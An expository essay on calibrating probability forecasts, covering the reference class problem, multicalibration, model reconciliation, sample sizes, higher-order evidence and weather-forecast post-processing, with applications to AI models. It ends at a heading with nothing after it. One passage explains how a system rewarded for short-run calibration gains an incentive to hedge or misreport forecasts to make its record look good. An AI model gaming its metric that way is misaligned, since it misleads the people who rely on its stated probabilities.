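Alan Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability informative enough to guide decisions, which would include a mechanistic probability derived from the case itself. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* applies the argument to a doctor who thinks that a patient has a 10% chance of a stroke in the next five years. Whether the doctor means a physical tendency in the patient or a degree of belief, someone has to decide which facts about the patient the number should reflect.

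The same is true of coins. A hand-tossed coin has a 50% probability of landing heads, but that changes once one takes into account the starting side, who is tossing and how well that person controls the spin. Likewise, the pump's 0.9 is the probability that a pump will last the year given what the model takes into account, such as age and load. A model that also included water quality might give the same pump 0.6.

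Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. John Smith then has no unconditional probability of living to 61, only a probability given some description of him, such as that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that even the description doesn't determine a number, because two mortality tables can give different rates for it. Hájek also concedes that we still have to decide which description to use.

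A mechanism helps us choose which past cases count by showing which features should matter. The physics of coin tossing, for example, is a reason to sort past tosses by starting side rather than by the date on the coin. Roth and Tolbert accept this use of theory but add that the theory needs checking against data, which may fit several theories equally well.

### Systems that make many predictions

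Roth and Tolbert think that the problem largely goes away for a system that makes many predictions. They imagine a hospital whose model predicts, for thousands of patients, whether each will be readmitted within 12 weeks. Nobody can observe one patient's probability, but the hospital can check averages. Roth and Tolbert call a model ε-consistent with a reference class if its average prediction over the class is within ε of the observed rate. In symbols, for a model f, outcomes F coded 0 or 1, and a class S,

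|E[f(e) | e ∈ S] − E[F(e) | e ∈ S]| ≤ ε.

A model is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class in some chosen collection. The classes may overlap, so there is no need to pick one for each patient. They can also depend on the model's predictions, such as "patients over 70 to whom the model gave a probability of 0.2".

Ordinary calibration can hide large errors that cancel out. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) studied a system that estimates the probability that a small language model's answer is correct. The system had already been calibrated by topic. For the 87 computer-security answers it rated 70% to 80% likely to be correct, its average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% were correct. The study then sorted these answers by whether the model had considered several plausible answers in its written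 reasoning.

| Written reasoning | Average estimate | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 76.4% | 90.6% |

This example was chosen to illustrate the point, so the gaps may be smaller for other topics. But adding classes based on the reasoning to those based on topic lowered the Brier score across four sets of questions, by 4.5% to 15.0%.

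To correct a model, we find a class of cases where its average prediction differs from how often the event happened, and shift its predictions there by the size of the gap. This lowers the Brier score by the class's share of all cases times the square of the gap. Since the score can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually end.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that the choice of classes should follow from the decisions being made, and that the reference class problem is therefore not really a problem. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting wet without one is a loss of 3. You should carry it whenever the probability of rain is above 0.25. To predict your total loss over a year under this policy, you only need forecasts that are right on average over the days when the forecast is above 0.25, and right on average over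 the days when it is below. Similarly, a plant that replaces every pump with less than a 0.8 probability of lasting the year should check whether its model is right on average for pumps with predicted probabilities above 0.8, and for those with predictions below it.

### Using disagreement to refute a model

Two models can be consistent with every class anyone has thought of and still disagree about many cases. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein addressed this in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) by treating the cases where the models disagree as a new class, which at least one model must be wrong about.

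Suppose a plant has two models of pump survival and the outcomes for 1,000 pumps. Both models predict that 80% will last the year, and 80% do. But on 200 of the pumps, model A's predictions are well above model B's, averaging 0.90 against 0.70. The share of those 200 that lasted must differ from at least one of these averages by 0.10 or more. Suppose 144 lasted, or 72%. That is nearly six standard errors below model A's average, so the plant should lower A's predictions for these pumps by 0.18. This improves A's Brier score over all 1,000 pumps by 0.2 × 0.18² = 0.0065. The plant should separately check the pumps where B's predictions are higher, because errors in opposite directions could cancel if it combined the two groups.

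The plant repeats this until the models rarely disagree. The argument doesn't depend on where the models came from, so A could be a causal model of the pump and B a table of how often past forecasts came true.

Roth and Tolbert calculate how much data this takes. Suppose both models start with a Brier score of 0.1 or less, and we want them to agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence that the procedure works. They estimate that this takes about 34,000 cases with known outcomes. That figure is only a rough guide because their formula leaves out constant factors. The number of cases needed doesn't grow with the number of facts recorded about each one.

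In practice the procedure converges quickly. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,517 runs on pairs of models that predicted outcomes such as income, reoffending and credit risk. The study used a fairly loose standard, counting only differences of more than 0.2 as disagreements. Every run finished in one to seven rounds, and almost all ended with no such disagreements left on cases held back for testing. The models also became more accurate.

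However, agreement doesn't make the result uniquely right. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled a set of models two at a time, the result depended on the order. On one income dataset, the final mean squared error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another.

### Why Alfred's case stays open

We can't infer from any of this whether Alfred paid. The plant could refute model A because 200 pumps were enough to estimate a rate. If two models disagree only about Alfred, his single outcome, 0 or 1, can't show whether 0.10 or 0.33 was the better forecast.

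Being part of a large system may not settle his probability, because two models that agree on 95% of cases may still disagree about him. Two teams could also reconcile the same models in different orders and end up with different numbers for him, even though both resulting models fit the data well. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for individual cases. They show that two equally well-supported models can't disagree about a large part of the population.

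Good calibration on past cases is usually enough for an organization that makes thousands of similar decisions. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* suggests judging such an organization's policy as a whole instead of each decision. Past calibration still gives some reason to trust a single forecast, but a patient choosing a treatment for breast cancer faces only one or a few such decisions and can't expect errors to average out. More caution makes sense for that patient than for someone making a long series of small bets.

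### How many cases are enough?

If an assistant is right on a fraction p of n independent answers, the standard error of that fraction is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If 90 out of 100 answers were right, the standard error of the hit rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03. The usual margin is two standard errors either way, so the estimated hit rate is 90%, give or take 6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

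| Cases, with 90% right | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 25 | 12 |
| 100 | 6 |
| 400 | 3 |
| 900 | 2 |
| 3,600 | 1 |

Dividing a record into groups quickly reduces the number of answers in each one. If a developer splits a thousand answers across ten confidence levels and ten topics, the average group has ten answers and a margin of error of about 19 points.

The pump's record has to pass this test before it counts as evidence against the pump's model. If the 70% comes from 7 survivors among 10 pumps, the model may still be right, because a true survival rate of 90% would produce seven or fewer survivors about 7% of the time. Chance would not plausibly explain a result of 70 survivors among 100 pumps.

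*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* gives an upper limit, valid for any mixture of forecasts, on the chance that a sample hides a forecaster's error. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are too high by 0.20 on average over a large population of cases. In a random sample of 200 cases, the chance that the average error comes out below 0.05 is at most about 10%. With 500 cases it is at most 0.4%. These limits cover the worst case, and the actual chance can be much lower. For example, if every forecast is 0.9 and 70% come true, the chance with 200 cases is below 1 in 100,000. The limits apply only if the sample is drawn at random from the same population as the future cases, which is much harder to arrange than collecting a large sample.

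Measuring rare failures takes far more data. If an assistant's true failure rate is q, the probability that it makes no mistakes in n answers is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives q ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 95% confidence, 100 answers without a mistake show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and 1,000 show that it is below about 0.3%.

To support a failure rate of one in a million, the assistant would need about three million answers in a row without a mistake. At 1,000 answers a day that would take more than eight years, and few developers leave a system unchanged for that long. By the same rule, the Space Shuttle's 24 safe flights before the loss of Challenger showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 8 per flight, which couldn't settle whether the engineers' estimate or the managers' was right. One or two early failures would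 be enough to refute a one-in-a-million claim, but a record of ordinary length can't confirm it.

### Borrowing from a larger class

A developer with a small class of past cases can use both its success rate and the rate of a larger class. Suppose an assistant has been right on 80% of all the answers it gave with 90% confidence, and on 19 of the 20 probability puzzles it answered at that confidence. The developer can estimate its chance of being right on the next puzzle from both the 95% rate for puzzles and the 80% rate for all answers.

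Some of the 95% is probably luck. If the assistant had 30 kinds of question with 20 answers each, and its true rate were 80% on all of them, about two kinds would still show 19 or 20 right answers. Partial pooling moves the small class's rate part of the way toward the larger class's rate. The beta formula for dice does this if the overall rate takes the place of the symmetry. If that rate has the weight of 50 cases, it counts as 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the estimate for puzzles is

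(40 + 19)/(50 + 20) = 0.84.

The weight should depend on how much the true rate varies between kinds of question, just as it depended on how much the rate varied between dice from one source. For an overall rate of p = 0.8, the earlier formula, p(1 − p)/s² − 1, gives these weights.

| Standard deviation between kinds of question (s) | Weight of the overall rate, in cases | Estimate for puzzles |
|---|---|---|
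| 2 points | 399 | 0.81 |
| 5.6 points | 50 | 0.84 |
| 10 points | 15 | 0.89 |
| 20 points | 3 | 0.93 |

The developer can estimate s from the record after removing the effect of chance. Suppose the hit rates for the 30 kinds of question have a standard deviation of 10.5 points. With 20 answers each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or 8.9 points. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the true rates is about √(10.5² − 8.9²) = 5.6 points, which gives the weight of 50. With only 30 kinds of question, this estimate is imprecise. The true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 9 points, so the estimate for puzzles could reasonably be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.88.

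Pooling also makes bad classes look better. If the assistant had got only 10 of the 20 puzzles right, the same formula would give 0.71. That is reasonable if puzzles are just one more kind of question. But an assistant with 80% accuracy would get 10 or fewer right less than once in 300 tries, so the developer should suspect that something specific is wrong with puzzles and investigate. When mistakes in a small class could be dangerous, it is safer to test that class separately than to rely on a pooled estimate.

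The larger class should also be relevant to the question at hand. If the assistant solves each puzzle by writing and running a program, its record on other questions it answered that way is probably a better guide than its record on all questions.

### When a record stops applying

Even a large record can mislead if the new cases differ from the old ones, and collecting more of the old kind won't reveal the problem. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows this for a common measure of a language model's confidence, which is how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. The measure works well when only one answer is correct. But a model asked to name a country that borders Germany can give nine different correct answers, and its measured confidence is then low even though every answer is right. As the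 number of correct answers rose, the models became more accurate while their measured confidence fell, and the loss of confidence was greater for larger models. Methods that had been the best calibrated on single-answer questions were badly miscalibrated when questions with several correct answers were mixed in.

If the mix of questions has changed but the kinds are familiar, the developer can reweight the record to match the new mix. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 88% when 80% of the questions are easy, but 77.5% when half are. The developer can check for such a change before any new outcomes are known by comparing the questions in the record with those now coming in, for example by topic, length or number of possible answers.

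Selection can also happen because some outcomes are recorded sooner or more often than others. If a model forecasts in January whether pumps will fail within the year, a pump that fails in March enters the record then, but one that survives enters only at the end of the year. In July, every January forecast with a known outcome will be about a pump that failed, so the model will look badly calibrated even if it isn't. Similarly, if users report mistakes more often than correct answers, the assistant's record will be too pessimistic. A large share of forecasts with no recorded outcome is a warning sign. The developer should wait until a whole batch of forecasts is due before scoring it, or follow up a random sample.

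A new version of the model is a reason to distrust the old record, because it may be more accurate overall and still be worse calibrated. Retesting it on the old questions is easy, but the answers may have been in its training data, so fresh questions are better. The old record is still useful evidence, and partial pooling determines how much weight to give it. If hit rates typically change by 5 percentage points between versions, an old rate of 80% has the weight of at most 63 cases, even if it came from a million answers. If the new version then gets 45 of its first 50 answers right, the estimated hit rate is (50.4 + 45)/(63 + 50) = 0.84.

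Changes to prompts and tools can matter as much as a new model but are easier to miss. Someone might shorten the system's instructions, or a search tool might start returning fewer results. Either would change the hit rate suddenly at a particular date, so each entry should include the model version, the prompt and the tools in use. About 100 recent answers are enough to notice a large change. If answers given with 90% confidence are still right 90% of the time, a batch of 100 has only about a 1% chance of having 82 or fewer right.

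Correlated outcomes make a record look larger than it is. Suppose 100 pump forecasts cover five sites with 20 pumps each, and the pumps at a site share the same water and the same maintenance crew. If outcomes at one site have a correlation of 0.2, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative is

100/(1 + 19 × 0.2) = 21.

The margin on a 90% survival rate is then 13 points instead of 6. A sign of this correlation is that failures cluster at certain sites. Chance alone would give the sites' survival rates a standard deviation of about 7 points, but this correlation would raise it to about 15. An AI system's errors can cluster in the same way if many of its answers rely on one faulty document.

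Finally, it may be unclear whether a forecast came true. If a pump breaks in June but runs until December after a repair, people may disagree about whether it lasted the year. Suppose that of 100 forecasts, 80 clearly came true, 10 clearly did not, and 10 are open to argument. The hit rate could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, and leaving out the doubtful cases gives 89%, near the top of that range. Two people can check how serious the problem is by grading the same entries without seeing each other's grades or the stated probabilities. If they often disagree, a larger record won't help until someone writes down what counts as lasting the year.

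## Decide when to adjust a probability by its record

Suppose the pump's record passes these checks. The assistant gave each of 100 similar pumps at different sites a 0.9 probability of lasting the year, and 70 of them lasted. Its model now gives 0.9 for another pump. The assistant has a strong case for reporting 0.7 instead if it knows nothing that sets this pump apart from the other 100, but a much weaker one if someone has confirmed the 0.9 in another way.

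### Roush's rule

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roush derives a rule for such cases from the Principal Principle. Let q be the claim that the pump will last the year, and x the assistant's credence in q. Let y be the objective probability of q given that credence, which is the height of the calibration curve at x. Here x is 0.9 and y is 0.7. The assistant knows that

P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y.

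The derivation has three steps.

1. When the assistant's credence in q is x, the objective probability of q is y. Its credence is x, so the objective probability of q is y.
2. The Principal Principle, extended from chance to any objective probability, requires a credence of y in a claim whose objective probability is y. Therefore P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.
3. On learning something, an agent should adopt the credences it already had on the supposition that it was true. So the assistant should move from x to y, or from 0.9 to 0.7.

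Step 1 is the weak point because it treats the probability given only the assistant's credence as the probability given everything the assistant knows. This is valid only if the assistant knows nothing else that distinguishes this pump from the others it rated at 0.9. Someone who has counted the red balls in an urn, for example, knows something about the next draw besides their own credence.

The assistant will rarely know y exactly, and it should make a smaller correction when the evidence for the curve is weaker. If its designer thinks there is a 60% chance that the true rate is 0.7 and a 40% chance that it is 0.9, the corrected probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78.

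The record can't replace the assistant's own judgment, because the assistant needs a probability before it can look up the correction on the curve. The correction can raise one probability and lower another. Suppose an assistant's claims come true 70% of the time when it gives them 0.6, and 85% of the time when it gives them 0.95. The rule raises 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers 0.95 to 0.85. If the assistant misreads a pump's age and gives 0.6 where a careful reading would have given 0.95, the rule returns 0.7 instead of 0.85, and the assistant can't detect the mistake from the record.

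Roush's formulation also solves a puzzle about self-doubt. An assistant that knows its own credences can't coherently be 99.5% sure of a claim while giving a 5% chance to being wrong about it, since that leaves at most 95% for the claim. Self-doubt therefore looks irrational. Roush treats the doubt as being about a separate, objective probability. The assistant can be 99.5% sure of a claim and suspect that such claims have an objective probability of 0.95 without breaking the laws of probability, provided it isn't completely certain of both its credence and its curve. It should still revise its credence, because the combination conflicts with the Principal Principle.

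### The pilot who is short of oxygen

Philosophers usually argue about such rules using a story like this one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurized plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges and maps support one answer to degree 0.99, but she has to calculate to find out which. She concludes that she has enough, which is the answer the evidence supports. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude reach the correct conclusion only half the time. How sure should she be that she has enough fuel?

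One answer is that she should stay at 0.99, because the gauges still support it and the state of her brain has no effect on the fuel in the tank. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, shows the problem with this answer by imagining a cocky pilot who accepts that people in his situation are right only half the time. He reasons that his calculation shows he has enough fuel, and that he concluded he has enough, so this must be one of the times he got it right. He is using the suspect calculation as evidence that the same calculation is correct. To rule this out, many philosophers add a principle called Independence, which says that an agent must estimate its reliability without relying on the reasoning in doubt.

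Other philosophers think Aisha should be nearly certain that she has enough fuel and also doubt that her evidence supports this. The problem is that, over many such flights, she could count each of her conclusions as correct, notice that she had been right far more than half the time, and infer that thin air doesn't affect her, without ever measuring the fuel left after landing. A developer who lets a model grade its own answers makes the same mistake. A calibration record is useful only if the outcomes are determined independently of the judgments it is meant to test.

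Calibrationists hold that Aisha's credence should match her expected reliability, so she should drop to 0.5. One objection is that she would be setting aside excellent evidence. Some critics think she should lower her confidence, but not to 0.5, because her total evidence still favors having enough fuel. Schoenfield and Sophie Horowitz have each also pointed out that a perfect reasoner who gives in to such doubts will become less accurate on average. This is true, but Aisha can't tell from the inside whether she is reasoning perfectly today.

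A person on the ground who reads the same instruments should stay at 0.99, because Aisha's altitude is no reason to doubt anyone else's arithmetic. The same evidence can justify different probabilities, depending on who works out what it supports. Likewise, if a language model makes mistakes in long calculations, designers can have a separate program do the arithmetic, and the model's record on arithmetic will no longer apply to the result.

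### Rules for matching credence to reliability

The philosopher Roger White formulated the calibrationist idea as a rule in 2009, though he did not endorse it. Under this rule, your credence in a conclusion you draw from some evidence should equal the reliability you would have expected of yourself beforehand.

In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz test White's rule on two doctors. Anton, an anesthesiologist, has to choose between dose A and dose B. The medical evidence supports B, and he concludes that B is right. Then the hospital's chef confesses that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and says that doctors who eat them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were actually ordinary porcini, but neither man knows this. In the next room, Anna has the same evidence and hears the same confession, but she has wrongly concluded that A is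 right. Under White's rule, Anton should be 60% confident in B and Anna 60% confident in A. The rule treats them as equally rational, although only Anton read the evidence correctly.

Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose a different rule, Evidential Calibration, which assigns the 60% to whichever dose the evidence actually favors. Anna too should then be 60% confident in B. Roush objects that Anna can't follow this rule, because Anna thinks the evidence favors A and can't tell from the chef's confession which way she went wrong.

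Schoenfield argues that calibrationists have no good choice between these two rules. White's rule uses the reliability of the agent's own judgment, so a good record can justify almost any conclusion. For example, someone with an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins might see a coin land heads 100 times and judge that the next toss will be tails. White's rule makes it rational for them to be confident of tails.

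Evidential Calibration, which sets your confidence in whatever the evidence supports equal to your reliability, can give even stranger results. Suppose you conclude from the weather data that tomorrow will be sunny. An oracle then tells you that you always misread such data. Signs of rain depress you into inventing arguments for sun, and signs of sun make you so afraid of disappointment that you predict rain. You now know that the data support rain and that your reliability is close to zero. Evidential Calibration therefore gives rain a near-zero probability and leaves you confident of sun.

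A similar rule fails for a parent who is 80% confident that their child will win a dance competition. The parent learns that their confidence in their children has always been 20 points too high, so the evidence now supports 60%. A rule that subtracts 20 points from whatever the evidence supports would then give 40%, correcting the same bias twice.

Schoenfield also finds Evidential Calibration hard to motivate. If a thermometer is right half the time and reads 53 degrees, we should be 50% confident that it is 53 degrees, and nobody would instead be 50% confident in whatever the temperature really is.

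We could avoid both rules by claiming that a person who has misread the evidence has no rational option left. But then a pilot who knows that her evidence settles the matter could reason that turning back is rational only if she read the gauges correctly, and that if she did, she has enough fuel and needn't turn back.

Schoenfield suggests treating White's version as a principle of reasoning, which would guide someone deciding what to think next but would not determine whether the resulting belief fits the evidence. This works well for AI systems because different parties usually do these two jobs. A system that needs a number to act on can correct its judgment by its record, while an evaluator with access to the evidence checks whether the judgment fits it. Anna's 60% for dose A would pass the system's test but fail the evaluator's. Ye (2022), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*,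 defends a different solution, Evidence-Discounting Calibrationism, which is meant to keep the link between credence and reliability while avoiding the difficulties of the traditional view.

Aisha's flight can also illustrate the base-rate fallacy, which Isaacs argues calibrationism commits. Suppose 95% of planes on her route carry enough fuel, and pilots in her state get the calculation right half the time whether or not they have enough. Her calculation then gives her no evidence about whether she has enough, so her confidence should stay at the base rate of 95%. A calibrationist who lowers it to 50% ignores the base rate.

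### Does Roush's rule escape these objections?

Roush's rule avoids the base-rate fallacy because the calibration curve shows how often claims held with a given credence are true. Its height at 0.99 is the share of flights that had enough fuel, among those on which pilots in Aisha's state were 99% sure they did. In the example that share is 95%, which is the right answer. But the curve depends on the base rate of the flights in the record, so it would mislead her on a route where planes often run short.

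It also gives sensible answers in the cases that are problems for Evidential Calibration. Anna can follow it, because it starts from the conclusion she actually reached. If such conclusions are right 60% of the time, she ends up 60% confident in dose A. That is still the wrong dose, but she couldn't have learned that from any rule without looking at the evidence again. If your confident forecasts of sun come true 2% of the time, the rule gives sun a probability of 0.02. The parent's confidence drops from 80% to 60% and stays there, because the curve describes the parent's original judgments, not the corrected ones. Developers should therefore log the original probability beside the corrected one, so that no one later runs the corrected one through the curve again.

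The objection that a good record can justify anything is harder to answer. Roush intends the rule as one requirement among several, since an agent must also obey the laws of probability and update on its evidence. But a good general record with coins would still seem to support someone who expects tails after 100 heads. Part of the answer is that Roush defines the curve for a particular claim and a particular subject, and predictions of tails after long runs of heads have their own, poor record. The difficulty is then choosing which past cases to count, which a developer can at least do something about.

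The objection about setting aside good evidence returns to the weak point in the derivation. Aisha's gauges are excellent, but she has to use her own impaired reasoning to draw a conclusion about fuel from their readings. If ground control repeats the calculation and radios the result, she has evidence that doesn't depend on her reasoning, and the curve for hypoxic pilots should no longer determine her probability. Evidence that doesn't depend on the kind of judgment a record measures should take precedence over that record. For example, a laboratory's 10,000 rolls of a die support a probability of 1/6 for a six, however badly the assistant does on other questions.

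### Why short-run calibration is a bad target

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that rewarding calibration over a short run gives forecasters a reason to hedge, which is a reason for developers not to reward it directly.

Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 0.9 on five of the next ten days and 0.1 on the other five. The reliability part of the Brier score penalizes any gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and luck alone will create some gap. If the forecaster is honest, the expected penalty is

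0.9 × 0.1/5 = 0.018.

If the forecaster says 0.5 every day, all ten days fall into one group, luck averages out better, and the expected penalty is

0.9 × 0.1/10 = 0.009.

A forecaster who hides everything they know about individual days halves their expected penalty. The hedging shows up in the full Brier score, which worsens from an expected 0.09 for honest forecasts to 0.25 for hedged ones.

A forecaster can also repair a bad record by misreporting. For example, a forecaster says there is a 0.8 probability of rain on each of five days, and it rains on only three. On the next five days, the forecaster is certain of rain but still says 0.8. It rains on all five, so the record looks perfect, with rain on eight of the ten days. A system trained to keep calibration error low on small batches of answers has the same incentive to misreport. It is safer to reward the Brier score, or another score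 that honest forecasts optimize, and to use the calibration curve only to correct the probabilities afterward.

### Fitting and testing a curve

The raw frequencies in a record are usually too noisy to use as they are, so developers fit a smooth or simplified curve through them. The most common method, Platt scaling, takes its name from the computer scientist John Platt, who introduced it in 1999 to turn a classifier's scores into probabilities. When the scores are already probabilities, one can apply it to their log-odds:

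log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b log(p/(1 − p)).

p is the stated probability and p′ is the corrected one. A computer finds the values of a and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If a = 0 and b = 1, p′ equals p. A slope b below 1 pulls every probability toward 1/2, which corrects overconfidence, and a slope above 1 pushes probabilities away from 1/2. The intercept a raises or lowers all the probabilities together.

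If a = 0, the correction raises the odds to the power b. With a slope of b = 0.7, a stated probability of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) becomes odds of 19^0.7 ≈ 7.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.89.

| Stated probability | Corrected with slope 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |

The same formula turns one in a million into about 1 in 16,000. That figure isn't credible if the record contains only answers between 0.05 and 0.95, because the formula is then extrapolating far beyond the data.

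Isotonic regression makes only the weaker assumption that the curve never goes down, and it merges neighboring groups that violate this assumption. Suppose an assistant has given 100 answers at each of four probability levels.

| Stated probability | Share that were right | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 72% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 85% |

Isotonic regression can fit a curve of almost any rising shape, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found, across many kinds of classifier, that Platt scaling did better with fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 cases to learn from. Isotonic regression also gives the same probability to answers that the assistant had rated differently, as with 0.7 and 0.8 here, which loses information if the 0.8 answers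 really are correct more often.

Any fitted curve will look good on the cases used to fit it. The developer should therefore set some cases aside, preferably the most recent ones, and check whether the corrected probabilities have a better Brier score on those cases than the original ones. The number of cases needed depends on the size of the error. If claims stated at 0.9 come true 70% of the time, changing 0.9 to 0.7 should improve the score by 0.2² = 0.04 per case, and about 80 held-out cases are enough for that gain to reach two standard errors. If they come true 85% of the time, changing 0.9 to 0.85 should improve the score by only 0.0025 per case, and the same test takes about 800 cases.

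The fitted slope also has a margin of error. If a small record gives a slope of 0.7, plus or minus 0.2, a probability of 0.95 could be corrected to anywhere from 0.81 to 0.93. If the correction doesn't clearly improve the probabilities on held-out cases, the developer should leave them alone or apply only part of the correction.

### How a trivia record distorts a die

Suppose a developer has done all this with thousands of trivia questions. The assistant is overconfident, the fitted slope is 0.7, and the correction works well on held-out trivia. The developer then applies the correction to every probability the assistant gives, including those about a fair die that a laboratory has tested.

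For a six, the assistant states 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. The correction gives odds of 0.2^0.7 = 0.324 to 1, a probability of 0.245. It does the same to the other five faces, so the six probabilities add up to 1.47. Suppose each face has a ticket that pays a dollar if that face comes up. If the assistant treated its corrected probabilities as fair prices, it would pay 24.5 cents for each of the six tickets. It would spend $1.47 to receive $1 and lose 47 cents on every roll.

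Dividing each number by 1.47 restores 1/6 for the fair die, but the same method gives wrong answers for a biased die. Suppose laboratory tests show that a die has a probability of 1/2 for a six and 1/10 for each other face. The correction leaves 0.5 unchanged and raises each 0.1 to 0.177, for a total of 1.38. Rescaling then lowers the probability of a six to 0.36, so a correction based on trivia answers has replaced the probability measured in the laboratory.

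A better-shaped curve wouldn't help. Let f(p) be the corrected value of p, and suppose there are n equally likely outcomes. Their corrected probabilities must add up to 1, so f(1/n) = 1/n. The corrected probability that one of k of these outcomes occurs must be k times as large, so f(k/n) = k/n. This holds for every fraction, so the only curve that keeps all probabilities consistent is the diagonal, which leaves them unchanged. Seidenfeld similarly warned that a curve from a set of questions is useless for recalibration unless one considers how the questions are connected. Questions about which face of a die will land up are very closely connected, because exactly one face will.

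This doesn't count against Roush's rule, which uses the curve for the claim in question. Trivia claims that the assistant rates at 1/6 may well be true 24.5% of the time, because it misremembers facts and dismisses some right answers too confidently. When it gives 1/6 for a face of a tested die, the claim is true one time in six. The mistake was to pool the two kinds of claim and let the pooled record override a probability based on a verified mechanism.

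The assistant's past mistakes are still a reason to doubt its calculation, but if it doesn't know which face an error would favor, each face should stay at 1/6. For the pump, the 0.9 comes from a model that nobody has independently verified, and the record consists of that model's forecasts for similar pumps. If the correction also works on held-out pumps, the assistant should report a probability close to 0.7.

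### Weather forecasts

Since the 1970s, the US National Weather Service has issued forecasts from a physical model corrected for its past errors. The model calculates how the atmosphere will develop from its current state, and statisticians then adjust the output using earlier forecasts and the weather that followed.

A weather service gets probabilities by running its model many times from slightly different starting conditions. This set of runs is called an ensemble, and the share of runs with rain is a mechanistic probability of rain. If the real weather behaved like one more run, it would fall outside the range of a 20-run ensemble 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. It usually does so more often, because ensembles tend to be too narrow. The starting points don't cover every measurement error. The runs also share much of the same simplified physics, such as approximate rules for clouds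 smaller than the model's grid, so they can all be wrong in the same direction.

Statistical post-processing corrects both the center and the width. A standard method replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution for which

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean)

variance = c + d × (ensemble variance),

and chooses a, b, c and d to fit past forecasts. If d is above zero, the corrected forecast is still more uncertain on days when the runs disagree.

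Suppose the ensemble runs for tomorrow morning have a mean of 2 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. Without correction, they give a 2% chance of frost. But past forecasts like this one were half a degree too warm on average, and after removing that bias, their errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The corrected distribution has a mean of 1.5 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, which gives a 16% chance of frost.

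This correction avoids the die's problem because it changes the whole temperature distribution instead of each probability separately. The corrected chances of a temperature below 0 °C, between 0 and 3 °C and above 3 °C are 16%, 68% and 16%, which add up to 100%. Where possible, developers of other systems should also correct the model's inputs or its full distribution of outcomes.

In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) tested a related method on real two-day temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. The corrected probabilities were much better calibrated than the raw ensemble's, and the corrected point forecast had a root-mean-square error 8% lower than the ensemble mean's. The corrected forecasts were still informative, with 90% intervals that were on average 66% shorter than intervals based only on the usual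 climate.

In *Neural Networks for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) compared several corrections for two-day temperature forecasts at weather stations in Germany. They scored the forecasts with an extension of the Brier score to whole distributions, where lower is again better.

| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 |
| One correction for all stations | 1.01 |
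| A separate correction for each station | 0.90 |
| Best neural network | 0.82 |

Much of the gain came from correcting each station using its own record. A station in a valley and one on a mountain can have opposite biases, which partly cancel in a pooled correction. Separate corrections were practical because every station adds a new outcome every day.

Weather services can also rebuild the record when they upgrade a model. They run the new version on past dates whose weather they know and fit the correction to the results.

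### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters have recently adopted models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics at each step. AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. The three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are now as good on average as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, and the center ranks the model among its best tools.

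The case for relying on the model is its forecasting record. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (2026) compared it with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season through September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about equally well. The official forecasts are a demanding standard because the people who write them can consult every available model, including this one.

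Lowry's figures cover only part of a season, and forecasts issued a few hours apart for the same storm are far from independent. The figures still give a forecaster good reason to put extra weight on the model when predicting where a storm will be in five days, but not yet when predicting how strong its winds will be.

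## What forecasting tournaments show

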